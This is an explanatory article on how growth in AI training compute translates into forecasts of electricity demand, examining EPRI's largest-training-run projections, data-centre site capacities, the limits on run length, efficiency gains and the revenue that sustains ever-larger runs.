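# What growth in AI training compute can and cannot tell us about future power demand

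## Training runs, power and what a forecast can describe

Each year since 2018, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have roughly quadrupled the computing they use to train their largest models. The biggest training runs also now need more power, even though chips have become more efficient. Forecasters extend these trends to estimate how much power AI will need later in the decade.

Any forecast built this way depends on customers and investors continuing to want more capable models. If they don't, nobody will pay for ever larger training jobs and the forecast will be too high. A trend in the single largest job is also a poor guide to a country's total demand, because it doesn't show how many companies will run jobs of that size or how much electricity they will use to serve customers. It is a better guide to what a particular place may face. Companies still run the largest jobs at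 a few very large sites, and a grid that hosts one of those sites has to handle a load of roughly the forecast size, whatever the national total.

### Training a model and using it

Most of these systems are large language models, which generate text and computer code. Each contains billions, sometimes trillions, of adjustable numbers. During training, computers pass an enormous amount of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjust those numbers to improve its predictions. One such job is called a training run, and the final training run produces the released model. Before that run, developers do a great deal of computing on experiments, failed approaches and models that they never release. At OpenAI and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took less than a quarter of spending on research and development computing, according to *What you need to know about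 AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

The unit of computing is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimates that training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ostrovsky calculates that if everyone on Earth did one operation a second, 10²⁶ operations would take about 400 million years. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes much of the available data on AI computing, prepared the paper under contract for EPRI, a US non-profit institute for electricity research. Agreement between EPRI's figures and Epoch AI's is therefore not independent confirmation.

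A frontier model is one that ranks among the largest by training compute when it comes out. EPRI sets the cut-off at the top ten models for some trends and the top five for others, which is one reason its growth rates differ slightly from chart to chart.

Specialised chips, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs), do the arithmetic. Training compute equals the combined speed of the chips multiplied by the length of the run, so a developer can reach the same total with many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs at the Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and the run may have lasted around 120 days.

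Inference, or serving, is the use of a trained model to answer users or carry out tasks. A single chatbot reply takes very little electricity, but ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users. AI agents use far more electricity per request because they work through longer tasks. Training chips can often run inference too. When a training run ends, the operator usually moves the chips to other work because they cost too much to leave idle, so the site continues to draw power.

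### Power, energy and peak capacity

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the amount it uses over a period, measured in watt-hours. A heater that draws 1,000 watts (one kilowatt) for three hours uses three kilowatt-hours. A megawatt (MW) is a thousand kilowatts and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is the energy used by equipment that draws one gigawatt for a thousand hours, or about six weeks.

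An average American household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day, equivalent to a constant 1.2 kilowatts. One gigawatt would therefore supply just over 800,000 homes, though Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the figure at around a million.

Energy and power can give very different impressions of the same training run. Colossus had a peak capacity of about 150 MW when xAI trained Grok 3 there. If the run had drawn all of that for 120 days, it would have used 0.43 TWh. Using the same energy over 240 days would have required only 75 MW. Fuel use and emissions depend on energy, but whether a substation or power line can handle the load depends mainly on the highest power it has to carry. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of 0.31 TWh for training Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, which is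 about 0.2% of the energy that AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Yet xAI's cluster accounted for 5% of the local utility's peak demand in Memphis.

Forecasts of AI power, including EPRI's, usually refer to peak capacity, the most a site can draw with everything running. Average draw is lower. Epoch AI puts it at 60 to 80% of capacity for large AI data centres, because of idle time and maintenance. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (O'Brien, 2026) uses a wider range of 50 to 80% for giant sites that companies have proposed since 2021, partly because operators may not fill all the floor space with running equipment. Those proposals would add about 530 TWh of consumption at 50% and about 850 TWh at 80%.

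In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) gives another reason for the gap. Operators install servers gradually and often request a larger grid connection at the outset than they need. The research firm Gartner forecast 132 GW of power demand and 565 TWh of consumption in 2026 for all data centres, AI and otherwise, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). Over a full year, 565 TWh is an average of about 64 GW, so multiplying 132 GW by the hours in a year would give about twice the consumption Gartner expects.

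### Why a site draws more than its chips

Nvidia's H100 is rated at 700 watts, but running one takes more power than that because its server also contains ordinary processors, cooling and network equipment. A common server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per GPU. In a large cluster, further overheads bring the figure to around 1,500 watts, which is why the 100,000 H100s at Colossus needed 150 MW.

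Epoch AI did the same calculation for a newer Nvidia system, the GB200, at full load. The rest of the server brings the power draw to 1.53 times that of the GPUs alone. Switches between servers and the computers that manage them multiply this by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses multiply it by another 1.4. The combined factor is 2.44, so the GPUs in a one-gigawatt site draw roughly 410 MW. These figures are mostly based on manufacturers' specifications, and real sites vary, particularly in cooling efficiency.

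Published power figures also differ in what they include. Epoch AI ranks data centres by IT power, which covers all the computing equipment but not the cooling system, while facility power covers everything. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence for the site. The grid has to be able to supply the facility power, minus whatever the site generates itself.

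### Four quantities in the same unit

Four different quantities appear in discussions of AI and electricity, all of them in megawatts or gigawatts:

- Largest-run power is the peak power of the single largest training run at a given time. EPRI's main forecast is of this quantity.
- The power of all training is the sum over every training run under way at that time, at every company.
- Total AI power covers all AI data centres together, and so adds experiments and inference to training.
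- Site power is the peak capacity of one campus, cooling included, whatever work its chips are doing.

A hypothetical example shows how differently they can change. Suppose three companies train large models. Company A's run uses 300 MW on a 400 MW campus, the largest anywhere. Companies B and C use 200 MW each for their runs. All AI computing, including experiments and serving, uses 3,000 MW. The next year could go in several ways.

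B and C might stop training and use their chips for serving, while A doubles its run and expands its campus by 300 MW to house it. Alternatively, all three might keep training, and A might double its run without building anything, by linking its campus to others it owns and diverting 300 MW at those sites from serving. Or customers might be content with the models they have and use them more, in which case A cuts its next run to 200 MW and the companies build twenty new 100 MW sites for serving.

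| Peak power, MW | Largest run | All training | All AI computing | Largest site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 300 | 700 | 3,000 | 400 |
| B and C stop training | 600 | 600 | 3,300 | 700 |
| A links its campuses | 600 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 400 |
| Use grows, runs do not | 200 | 600 | 5,000 | 400 |

When B and C drop out, the largest run doubles while training as a whole shrinks. When A links its campuses, the largest run doubles again, but total AI power and the size of the largest site don't change. When AI use grows instead, the largest run falls by a third and total AI power rises by two-thirds. A correct forecast of the largest run would have correctly indicated the size of the largest site only in the case where A kept its run on one campus and enlarged that campus to fit.

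The real industry has similar mismatches. OpenAI had about 1.9 GW available for research, training and serving combined at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its best-known site, the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, had only 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Sites and training runs also don't always correspond one to one. EPRI notes that Amazon's planned campus for the AI developer Anthropic could host one enormous training run, but that Amazon may use it for smaller models or for serving if runs of that size prove unnecessary. xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built Colossus and trained Grok there, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the site's user.

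### How much power AI uses now

The AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 would have needed about 30 GW to run all at once. Epoch AI estimated this from the sales of five manufacturers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), multiplying the number of each chip sold by its rated power and then by 2.5 to account for the other power used at the site. The total is close to New York State's peak demand of about 31 GW, a fair comparison because both figures are peaks. The estimate has three weaknesses: Epoch extrapolated part of the last quarter, took the factor of 2.5 from one type of server, and counted chips as soon as they were sold, even if the buildings to house them were not ready.

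EPRI's August 2025 paper used a baseline of only 10 GW worldwide, half of it in the United States, based on chip counts from mid-2024 and other estimates for about the start of 2025. EPRI also allowed less for overhead, but the larger multiplier would only have raised its figure to about 12 GW. Most of the remaining gap is presumably chips sold in the meantime, so a baseline in this field can be badly out of date within a year.

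AI looks smaller when measured by energy use. According to Our World in Data's reading of IEA figures, AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025, or 0.5% of the world's electricity. That is an average of just under 18 GW, which is compatible with the 30 GW figure. Comparing the two is only a rough test of how hard the chips were working, because the 30 GW describes the end of a year of fast growth and the 155 TWh covers the whole year.

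There is no equally careful total for late 2026, but two rough estimates are close to each other. Epoch AI's 99 tracked sites have 20.4 GW of facility power. In September, when it tracked 86 sites, Epoch estimated in *AI data centers* that they held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the 99 sites hold a similar share of the world's AI power, the total is around 46 GW. The market research firm TrendForce expected data centres of all kinds to need 161 GW in 2026, with AI servers accounting for 33.4% of that, or about 54 GW, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai's *机构：预估2026年全球数据中心电力需求容量将达161GW，年增约31%* (2026). Neither estimate deserves much weight alone, but about 50 GW is a reasonable working assumption.

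Single sites reached the gigawatt scale during 2026. In early November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle, the Indiana campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic, first in the world at 1,037 MW of IT power, with SpaceXAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, at 946 MW. By the end of the month, its estimate for Colossus 2 was 1,246 MW. Each of these two sites is a few per cent of the worldwide total. Abilene came third at 824 MW, or about 1,150 MW including cooling, at Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4. These are all outsiders' estimates, based largely on satellite images and permits, and Epoch AI expects about one in five to be wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

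## How growth in training compute becomes a forecast of power

The power that a training run needs depends on the number of operations in the run, the number the hardware performs for each unit of energy, and the length of the run. Dividing the operations by the hardware's efficiency gives the energy, and dividing the energy by the duration gives the power:

power = training compute ÷ (run duration × energy efficiency)

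Training Grok 3, for example, took 4 × 10²⁶ operations over 120 days (about 10.4 million seconds), or 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At 150 MW, that comes to roughly 260 billion operations per joule (one joule is one watt for one second). That rate is 39% of the theoretical maximum for 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers, which is within the 30 to 40% that EPRI gives as typical for training runs. The match is partly circular, however. When a developer hasn't disclosed a model's compute, Epoch AI often estimates it from the hardware, according to the notes in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

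The yearly growth in power equals the growth in compute divided by the growth in both run length and hardware efficiency. If compute grows 4x a year, meaning that each year's figure is four times the previous one, while runs get 26% longer and hardware gets 40% more efficient each year, power grows by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or 2.27x a year. These inputs are close to the historical rates, and EPRI found that the power of the largest runs grew by 2.1x to 2.2x a year.

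### Where the inputs come from

EPRI assumes that training compute grows 4.2x a year, the rate Sevilla and Roldán (2024) estimated from frontier models released since 2018. The 90% confidence interval of 3.6x to 4.9x covers uncertainty about past growth but doesn't account for the chance that growth will slow. EPRI considers a slowdown almost certain by the 2030s and calls its extension of the trend to 2030 a simplification.

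The efficiency figure comes from two studies of chips. Among nine widely used AI chips released since 2019, operations per watt improved by 40% a year, though the small sample leaves a range of 30 to 60%. Hobbhahn and colleagues (2023) found 26% a year in a much larger set of chips used between 2010 and 2023, which makes their estimate statistically more reliable but perhaps less representative of the leading chips. EPRI averages the two to get its low estimate of 33%.

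The high estimate of 52% also includes a change in number format. Developers have mostly trained models with 16-bit numbers, and in theory a chip can do twice as many operations for the same energy with 8-bit numbers. EPRI spreads that doubling over five years, which raises annual efficiency growth from 1.33x to about 1.52x. The actual gain may be smaller, since lower precision can make training less effective.

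Recent chips don't show which estimate is better. Nvidia's B200 came out two years after the H100 and is about 62% more efficient, an improvement of 27% a year. Google's sixth-generation AI chip is 67% more efficient than the previous one, which came out just over a year earlier.

EPRI assumes in its efficiency figure that the extra power for servers and cooling stays in proportion to the chips, and that developers don't get better at keeping chips busy. A developer that raised utilisation from 35% to 50% could do the same training run in the same time with 30% fewer chips.

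EPRI assumes that training runs will lengthen by only 10 to 20% a year, because it expects competition to discourage much longer runs. Past growth was faster, at 26% a year for notable models since 2010 and about 50% a year for frontier models since 2018. Many runs now last around 100 days. The longest disclosed run among recent large models was 180 days, for Falcon-180B.

The last column below shows how much the 2030 forecast changes, after five years of compounding, between the two ends of each range.

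| Input | Past annual growth | Assumed annual growth | Difference in 2030 power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 4.7x |
| Energy efficiency | 26% to 40% | 33% to 52% | about 2x |
| Run duration | 26% to 50% | 10% to 20% | 1.5x |

Uncertainty about compute matters more than the other two combined, even before allowing for a break in the trend.

### From growth rates to gigawatts

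With the middle of each range, power grows by 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42), or about 2.57x a year. Starting from 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would need:

- 260 MW in early 2026
- 660 MW in early 2027
- 1.7 GW in early 2028
- 4.4 GW in early 2029
- about 11 GW in early 2030.

EPRI ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times, drawing each of the three rates at random from its range. The main estimate was 2.6x a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2x and 2.9x. Combining the slowest compute growth with the fastest gains in efficiency and duration gives 2.0x, and the opposite combination gives 3.3x, but random draws rarely produce results this extreme.

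The published forecast is 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. Five full years of growth from exactly 100 MW would give 5 to 20 GW, so the forecast implies a starting point just under 80 MW or slightly less than five years of growth. EPRI describes its baseline only as "around 100 MW" and takes it from a fitted trend line, which could explain the difference.

EPRI also considers the upper part of the range less achievable. It did not model whether anyone could supply that much power, and it doubts that 10 GW runs will be feasible by 2030, even if companies spread them over several sites. A 16 GW run would need more than 1% of US generating capacity.

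EPRI also plots a simpler forecast that extends the 2.2x historical growth in power without modeling the causes of that growth. The main forecast is higher largely because EPRI expects the length of training runs to grow more slowly than it has, so the same growth in compute would require more chips working at once.

### How long a run can last

The argument for a limit on the duration of training runs is that algorithms and chips keep improving. Suppose a company has fixed the date on which it wants to finish a model. It can start training now, or wait and use better algorithms and newer chips. Each day of waiting leaves less time for training but makes the remaining days more productive. At some run length these two effects balance, and any longer run would produce a worse model than one that started later.

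If productivity improves at a steady exponential rate, the best length for a training run is one divided by that rate. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by 3x a year, so developers can get the same result with a third of the compute, and that chips deliver 1.35x as much computing per dollar each year. Multiplying the two gives a improvement of about 4.05x a year. The exponential rate is the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4, and one divided by 1.4 is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's central estimate is also 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. An earlier version of the analysis, which EPRI cites, put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

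Epoch AI also found that training time grew by 1.4x a year among 38 large language models released since 2020. On that trend, frontier runs would reach the limit around May 2027, although the date could fall anywhere between August 2025 and September 2029.

EPRI assumes that training runs lengthen more slowly, by 15% a year, which would turn a 100-day run into a 200-day run by 2030, still below the limit. Epoch AI's figures imply a more abrupt change. While runs lengthen by 40% a year, compute growth of 4.2x a year requires power to grow by about 2.1x a year, using the middle estimate for efficiency. Once runs stop lengthening, the same compute growth requires power to grow by 3.0x a year.

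Companies might keep expanding their clusters at the old pace instead of building much faster. Power would then still grow by 2.1x a year, and compute growth would drop to 3.0x. The formula is consistent with both outcomes. Epoch AI calls this an important uncertainty in the forecast and cites it as the reason for also publishing the simpler historical projection. For a utility, a limit on training duration could mean a much larger load or no change, depending on how fast developers can obtain chips and buildings or whether they link several sites.

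### Why better chips may not save power

Efficiency raises a similar problem. Suppose a developer has a 1 GW site and its next chips do 40% more operations per joule. It could train its planned model using 714 MW, or it could keep using the full gigawatt and train with 40% more compute. If power limited the size of its models, it would probably do the latter. Efficiency would then increase compute growth without changing power growth. Lower-precision arithmetic could have the same effect.

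EPRI acknowledges the problem but gives reasons to keep the formula. Companies' near-term plans for very large sites suggest that power isn't limiting them yet. Compute growth has also stayed close to 4x a year through many changes in the industry. And a developer can't always use a sudden improvement in chips immediately, because a larger run also requires a larger model, more training data and preliminary experiments.

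These links affect the simulation too. If compute grows fastest when chips improve fastest and runs lengthen most, some of the uncertainty cancels out. Setting all three inputs to their low values gives power growth of 2.5x a year, and setting them all to their high values gives 2.7x. The range of 2.2x to 2.9x may therefore be too wide if the trends continue, but it would still be too narrow if compute growth broke from its trend, because the simulation doesn't model a break.

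### Other forecasts from 2024 and 2025

Other researchers have extended different trends, such as cost. EPRI, citing Cottier and colleagues (2024), reports that the cost of training frontier models has risen by 2.4x a year, whether one counts the upfront price of the cluster or only the share that a training run uses up. xAI's Memphis cluster cost an estimated $7 billion. If costs kept growing by 2.4x a year, a single cluster would cost about $560 billion after five years.

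Converting EPRI's gigawatts into dollars gives similar sums. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. At that price, the hardware and buildings for a training run of 4 to 16 GW would cost between $130 billion and $510 billion.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., 2024) examines whether supplies of chips, power and training data would allow training compute to keep growing 4x a year. It concludes that this is possible through 2030 and would require over 5 GW, according to Epoch AI. Feasibility doesn't establish that anyone will want to pay for such a training run.

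*AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, published in January 2025 by the US policy research organisation RAND, contains two forecasts that are easy to confuse. The first extends growth in the supply of AI chips and finds that all AI data centres together would need 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. The second extends growth in training compute and finds that one training site might need as much as 1 GW in 2028 and 8 GW in 2030. The technology site TweakTown quotes this second forecast in *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. RAND did not calculate the 8 GW as a share of the 327 GW, so either forecast could prove right even if the other is wrong.

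Pilz also led an April 2025 study of AI supercomputers. According to Epoch AI, the power demand of the leading machines had doubled every year, and on that trend the largest would need 9 GW in 2030. This matches five doublings from the 280 MW that Epoch AI gives for Colossus. However, comparing only the record holders suggests slower growth. The record rose from 13 MW in January 2019, held by the US government machine Summit, to 280 MW with Colossus, which is growth of about 1.65x a year. At that rate, it would reach only about 3.4 GW in 2030.

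| Forecast | Trend or question | What the figure covers | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, main | Compute, adjusted for efficiency and duration | Largest run | 4 to 16 GW |
| EPRI, historical | Power of past runs | Largest run | about 4 GW |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Can compute keep growing by 4x? | Largest run | over 5 GW |
| RAND, one location | Training compute | Largest training location | up to 8 GW |
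| Pilz and colleagues | Power of leading supercomputers | Largest supercomputer | 9 GW |
| RAND, total | Supply of AI chips | All AI data centres | 327 GW |

The forecasts in the first five rows broadly agree, but they share much of their evidence. Epoch AI's researchers worked on several of them, and Pilz led two of the studies. All the single-run and single-site forecasts draw on the same few years of rapid growth, so they will probably all be wrong if that growth ends.

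Growth so far is consistent with RAND's total. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by about 2.5x a year since 2024. Allowing for efficiency gains of 40% a year, the power needed for those additions is growing by about 1.8x a year. If total AI power grew at the same rate from the 30 GW of late 2025, it would reach about 54 GW at the end of 2026 and a little over 300 GW at the start of 2030. This shows only that chip supply has kept growing roughly as RAND assumed, and isn't evidence that it will do so for three more years.

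### Sites have kept pace with the forecast

Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the IT power of the largest data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3x a year, near the bottom of EPRI's range.

The record for computing capacity at one site has grown by 3.3x a year, compared with 2.3x for power. Dividing the first rate by the second gives efficiency growth of about 40% a year, which seems to confirm the efficiency input. But Epoch AI calculates most sites' computing capacity from their power and the efficiency of common chips, so some agreement was inevitable. The computing trend also rests on only ten records, and its growth rate varied from 2.3x to 5.1x when Epoch AI simulated errors in the data. The power trend is similarly short, so its growth of 2.3x can't be reliably distinguished from EPRI's main estimate of 2.6x.

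In absolute terms, the largest sites have more power capacity than the largest training run is projected to need. Growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year from 100 MW at the start of 2025 implies that the largest run would draw about 400 to 640 MW in October 2026. New Carlisle, at just over 1 GW of IT power, has more than enough capacity for a run of that size. RAND had expected a single training location to need up to 1 GW by 2028, and sites of that capacity arrived in 2026, though a run needn't use all of its site's capacity.

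Growth in site power may slow. The largest site Epoch AI expects is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which would reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. If the power of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, it would be around 3,600 MW by then. Epoch AI lists planned sites only once construction has started, so a later project or an expansion could close some of the gap.

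### Known training runs have not

The largest training run with a public estimate is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Our World in Data. Grok 3 took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP nineteen months earlier, so the record grew by about 1.7x a year. If it had grown by 4.2x a year, the largest run by September would have been 3.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times as large as Astra's.

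Grok 3 is a high starting point for measuring growth because it was unusually large for its time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about a twentieth as much compute. From GPT-4 to Astra, the record for training compute grew about 3.0x a year, still well below 4.2x.

According to Epoch AI, the largest site's computing capacity went from the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025 to a projected 1.1 million in July 2026. That is an increase of 5.5 times, compared with 2.35 times for the compute used in the largest known training run over the same period.

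Long-term averages hide this slowdown because two slow years at the end of a long series have little effect on the fitted trend. Our World in Data still finds growth of 4.3x a year among notable models since 2010, and Epoch AI finds about 5x a year among frontier language models since 2020.

There may be larger runs that outsiders can't measure. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading models, have no compute estimate. Developers also rarely announce when a run begins, so a run under way will be missing from the data until the model comes out.

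The available evidence doesn't suggest that most of Anthropic's products depend on a much larger training run. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) says that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Another participant pointed out that its largest models could still have used more. This evidence is second-hand, but it indicates that a model can be among the most capable without being among the largest by compute.

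Developers have also used computing for work other than final training runs. OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, even though Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development computing in 2024 and projected about $9 billion for 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI explains that companies were spending heavily on experiments to find the best training methods. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said such experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. The delay in larger final runs could end quickly once developers are confident in a method, and Astra's run exceeded the roughly 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-4.5.

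The formula gives a rough estimate of the power that Astra's run needed. If hardware efficiency improved by 40% a year from Grok 3's level, a run of 150 days would have taken about 170 MW and a run of 90 days about 280 MW. Both figures are well below the 400 to 640 MW that EPRI's growth rates imply for autumn 2026. However, the run may have lasted less than 90 days or more than 150, and OpenAI's hardware may have been more or less efficient than assumed.

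If compute continued to grow at the 3.0x rate seen between GPT-4 and Astra, and EPRI's middle estimates for efficiency and duration were right, the power demand of the largest training run would grow by about 1.8x a year. Starting from the same 100 MW in early 2025, it would reach about 2 GW in 2030 instead of 11 GW.

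## The assumption that demand for the most capable models persists

Whether the largest training run draws 2 GW or 11 GW in 2030 depends mainly on how much developers are willing and able to spend on it. Anyone who extrapolates the growth in training compute assumes that developers will spend more each year because customers and investors will keep wanting better models.

### How one run pays for the next

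A developer trains a larger model that performs better than the previous one, and customers pay for the improvement. The developer uses this revenue, along with money from investors who expect more sales, to build a larger cluster for the next model. The power formula takes compute growth as given and leaves this loop out.

A model's errors fall in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. It has held over many orders of magnitude, but the gains shrink. If each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, the first increase removes 20% of the original amount, the second 16% and the third about 13%. Each increase also requires ten times as much additional compute as the one before, so customers have to pay much more for later gains than for earlier ones.

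Customers also start paying for a model only after it has been trained. A developer has to order chips and put up buildings long before then, so lenders and shareholders finance each training run based on the sales they expect. Companies have already started building many of the sites they will use in 2027 and 2028, so a drop in demand would probably take a year or more to affect the size of training runs.

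Expensive electricity is unlikely to stop a developer from training a model it expects to sell. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that energy accounted for only 2 to 6% of the cost of developing each of four models, including GPT-4. Doubling the electricity bill would therefore have raised the total by at most 6%.

### What the next run costs

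Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of the final training run for 41 models, each among the ten largest by compute when it was released. Because a developer keeps its chips after a run, they counted only the electricity and the value the hardware lost during training. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year as better chips appear, so a cluster loses roughly 9% of its initial value over a 100-day run.

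The cost of training the most capable models has risen by 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Training GPT-4 cost $40 million, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. OpenAI or its partners had to spend twenty times the cost of the run in advance and recover the rest from other work on the same chips.

If the trend continues, the most expensive publicly announced model will cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027 and about $14 billion by the start of 2030. The table shows how large a $14 billion training cost would be for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion at the start of 2027, roughly OpenAI's current level. The $1 billion run would take 2% of that revenue.

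| Annual revenue growth | Revenue in early 2030 | Share needed for a $14 billion run |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | 28% |
| 1.5x | $170 billion | 8% |
| 2x | $400 billion | 3.5% |
| 2.4x | $690 billion | 2% |

The final training run also accounted for less than a quarter of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing, so the total would be at least four times the cost of that run. That would exceed the company's entire revenue if revenue didn't grow, but would be about 14% of revenue if it doubled every year.

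Training costs could rise faster than 2.4x a year. Compute growth of 4.2x and cost growth of 2.4x imply that a dollar bought about 1.75 times as much computing each year, whereas Epoch AI estimates 1.35x for chips. The figures cover different periods and models. Part of the gap probably comes from developers switching to number formats that chips process faster, which they can't keep doing forever. At 1.35x, costs would have to grow 3.1x a year to sustain compute growth of 4.2x, and the equivalent of early 2027's $1 billion training run would cost $30 billion by 2030.

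### Revenue and users so far

Revenue has to rise by about 24% a quarter to keep up with cost growth of 2.4x a year. According to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% in the second quarter of 2026 and by almost 50% in the third. It reached $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third, when it reached $16.96 billion. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic includes sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

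The IEA found similar growth across the main providers. By their own figures, active users tripled in a year and revenue rose fivefold, so revenue per user grew by about two-thirds. User numbers can't triple for much longer, because ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users and tripling that twice would exceed the world's population. Most future revenue growth will have to come from each customer spending more.

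OpenAI's most recent revenue figures are weaker. Its annualised revenue (the current monthly rate scaled up to a year) was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. It was still about $50 billion in early December, almost a fifth below the company's forecast for the quarter, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI misses internal revenue targets at $50bn annualised, WSJ reports* (2026). Two flat months at one company don't establish that demand for AI has peaked, since some of the customers OpenAI expected may have gone to a competitor.

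OpenAI also spent slightly more than twice its revenue in the third quarter, leaving an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That loss was up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, but it fell from 150% of revenue to 109%. Anthropic was much closer to breaking even, with an operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted margin of 15%.

Demand has held so far. Revenue at both companies has grown faster over the past year than training costs have historically, though OpenAI's growth has paused. But a company can sell more AI without training a much larger model, and these revenue figures don't show how much of the growth depended on larger training runs.

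### Whether larger runs still bring better models

During 2024 and 2025, several news reports suggested that developers were seeing smaller gains from pretraining. This is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. EPRI thought it premature to expect a slowdown. It cited an estimate that there was enough text for several more years of growth, and noted that developers could also use images, video and audio.

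Much better data appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own pretraining measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki measured loss, or log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that a model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and a later model with a score of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the later model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 47%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4.

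METR, a group that evaluates AI models, then fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. In response, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve, which shows that its loss has also been falling, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

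Pretraining is clearly still improving. But OpenAI plotted loss against time, so the data can't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Under the usual scaling laws, steady exponential growth in compute makes loss fall a little more slowly each year, so steady growth alone wouldn't explain a sevenfold acceleration. Better algorithms, better data, or an abrupt increase in the size of runs could be responsible.

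gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, favours a combination. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of research all at once, and used spare computing capacity for a quick series of larger runs. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but considers it the explanation that others have to beat. It fits the available compute estimates, since GPT-6 Astra used nearly five times as much as GPT-4.5. If gw is right, most of the acceleration was catching up, and nobody should expect loss to keep falling at the new rate.

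The measurements have weaknesses too. The test data are a small sample of OpenAI's own code. Models from different years split text into tokens differently, which can affect the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports his concern but expresses doubt about it.

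According to the same post, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining scores despite being almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at tasks.

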